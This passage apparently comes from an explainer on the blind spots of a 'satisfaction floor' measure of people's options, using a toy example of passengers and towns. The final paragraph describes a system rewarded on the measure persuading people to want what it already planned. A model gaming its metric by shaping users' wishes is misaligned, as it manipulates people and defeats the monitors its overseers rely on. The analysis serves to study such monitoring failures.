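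The floor also describes only the period in the records, not the position people are in when it ends. After a perfect day's service from J, the records give the maximum of 1.58 bits, but every passenger is now in a town that nobody can leave. If the passengers each want a town at random again the next day, only a third of them will get what they want. Both p and q will be 1/3, and the floor will be zero. The monitor detects the loss a day late, when nobody can reverse it. To warn people earlier, it would need a model of where they can go from each town, which the measures of potential power provide.

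The records may not show the loss even then, because people often stop wanting what they can't have. Suppose everyone in A comes to want only A. They all succeed, so p is 1. If the list still contains three goals, q is 1/3 and the formula again gives 1.58 bits, although an onlooker would learn nothing and nobody in A has any choice. The bound doesn't hold here because it assumes the three goals are equally common. A monitor could notice the change by counting how often people pursue each goal, but the count wouldn't show whether they had given up on B and C or never wanted to go there.

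Records of attained goals also leave out the options people keep in reserve. If someone has never tried to leave a town, the records don't show whether they could. If a company removed a way of cancelling its service, the records of customers who had never tried to cancel would not change, even if some had signed up only because they could cancel.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn against using the satisfaction floor to train a system, because rewarding the system on its own measurement corrupts that measurement. For example, a transport service that earned more for a higher p could persuade people to ask for whichever town it was already going to.
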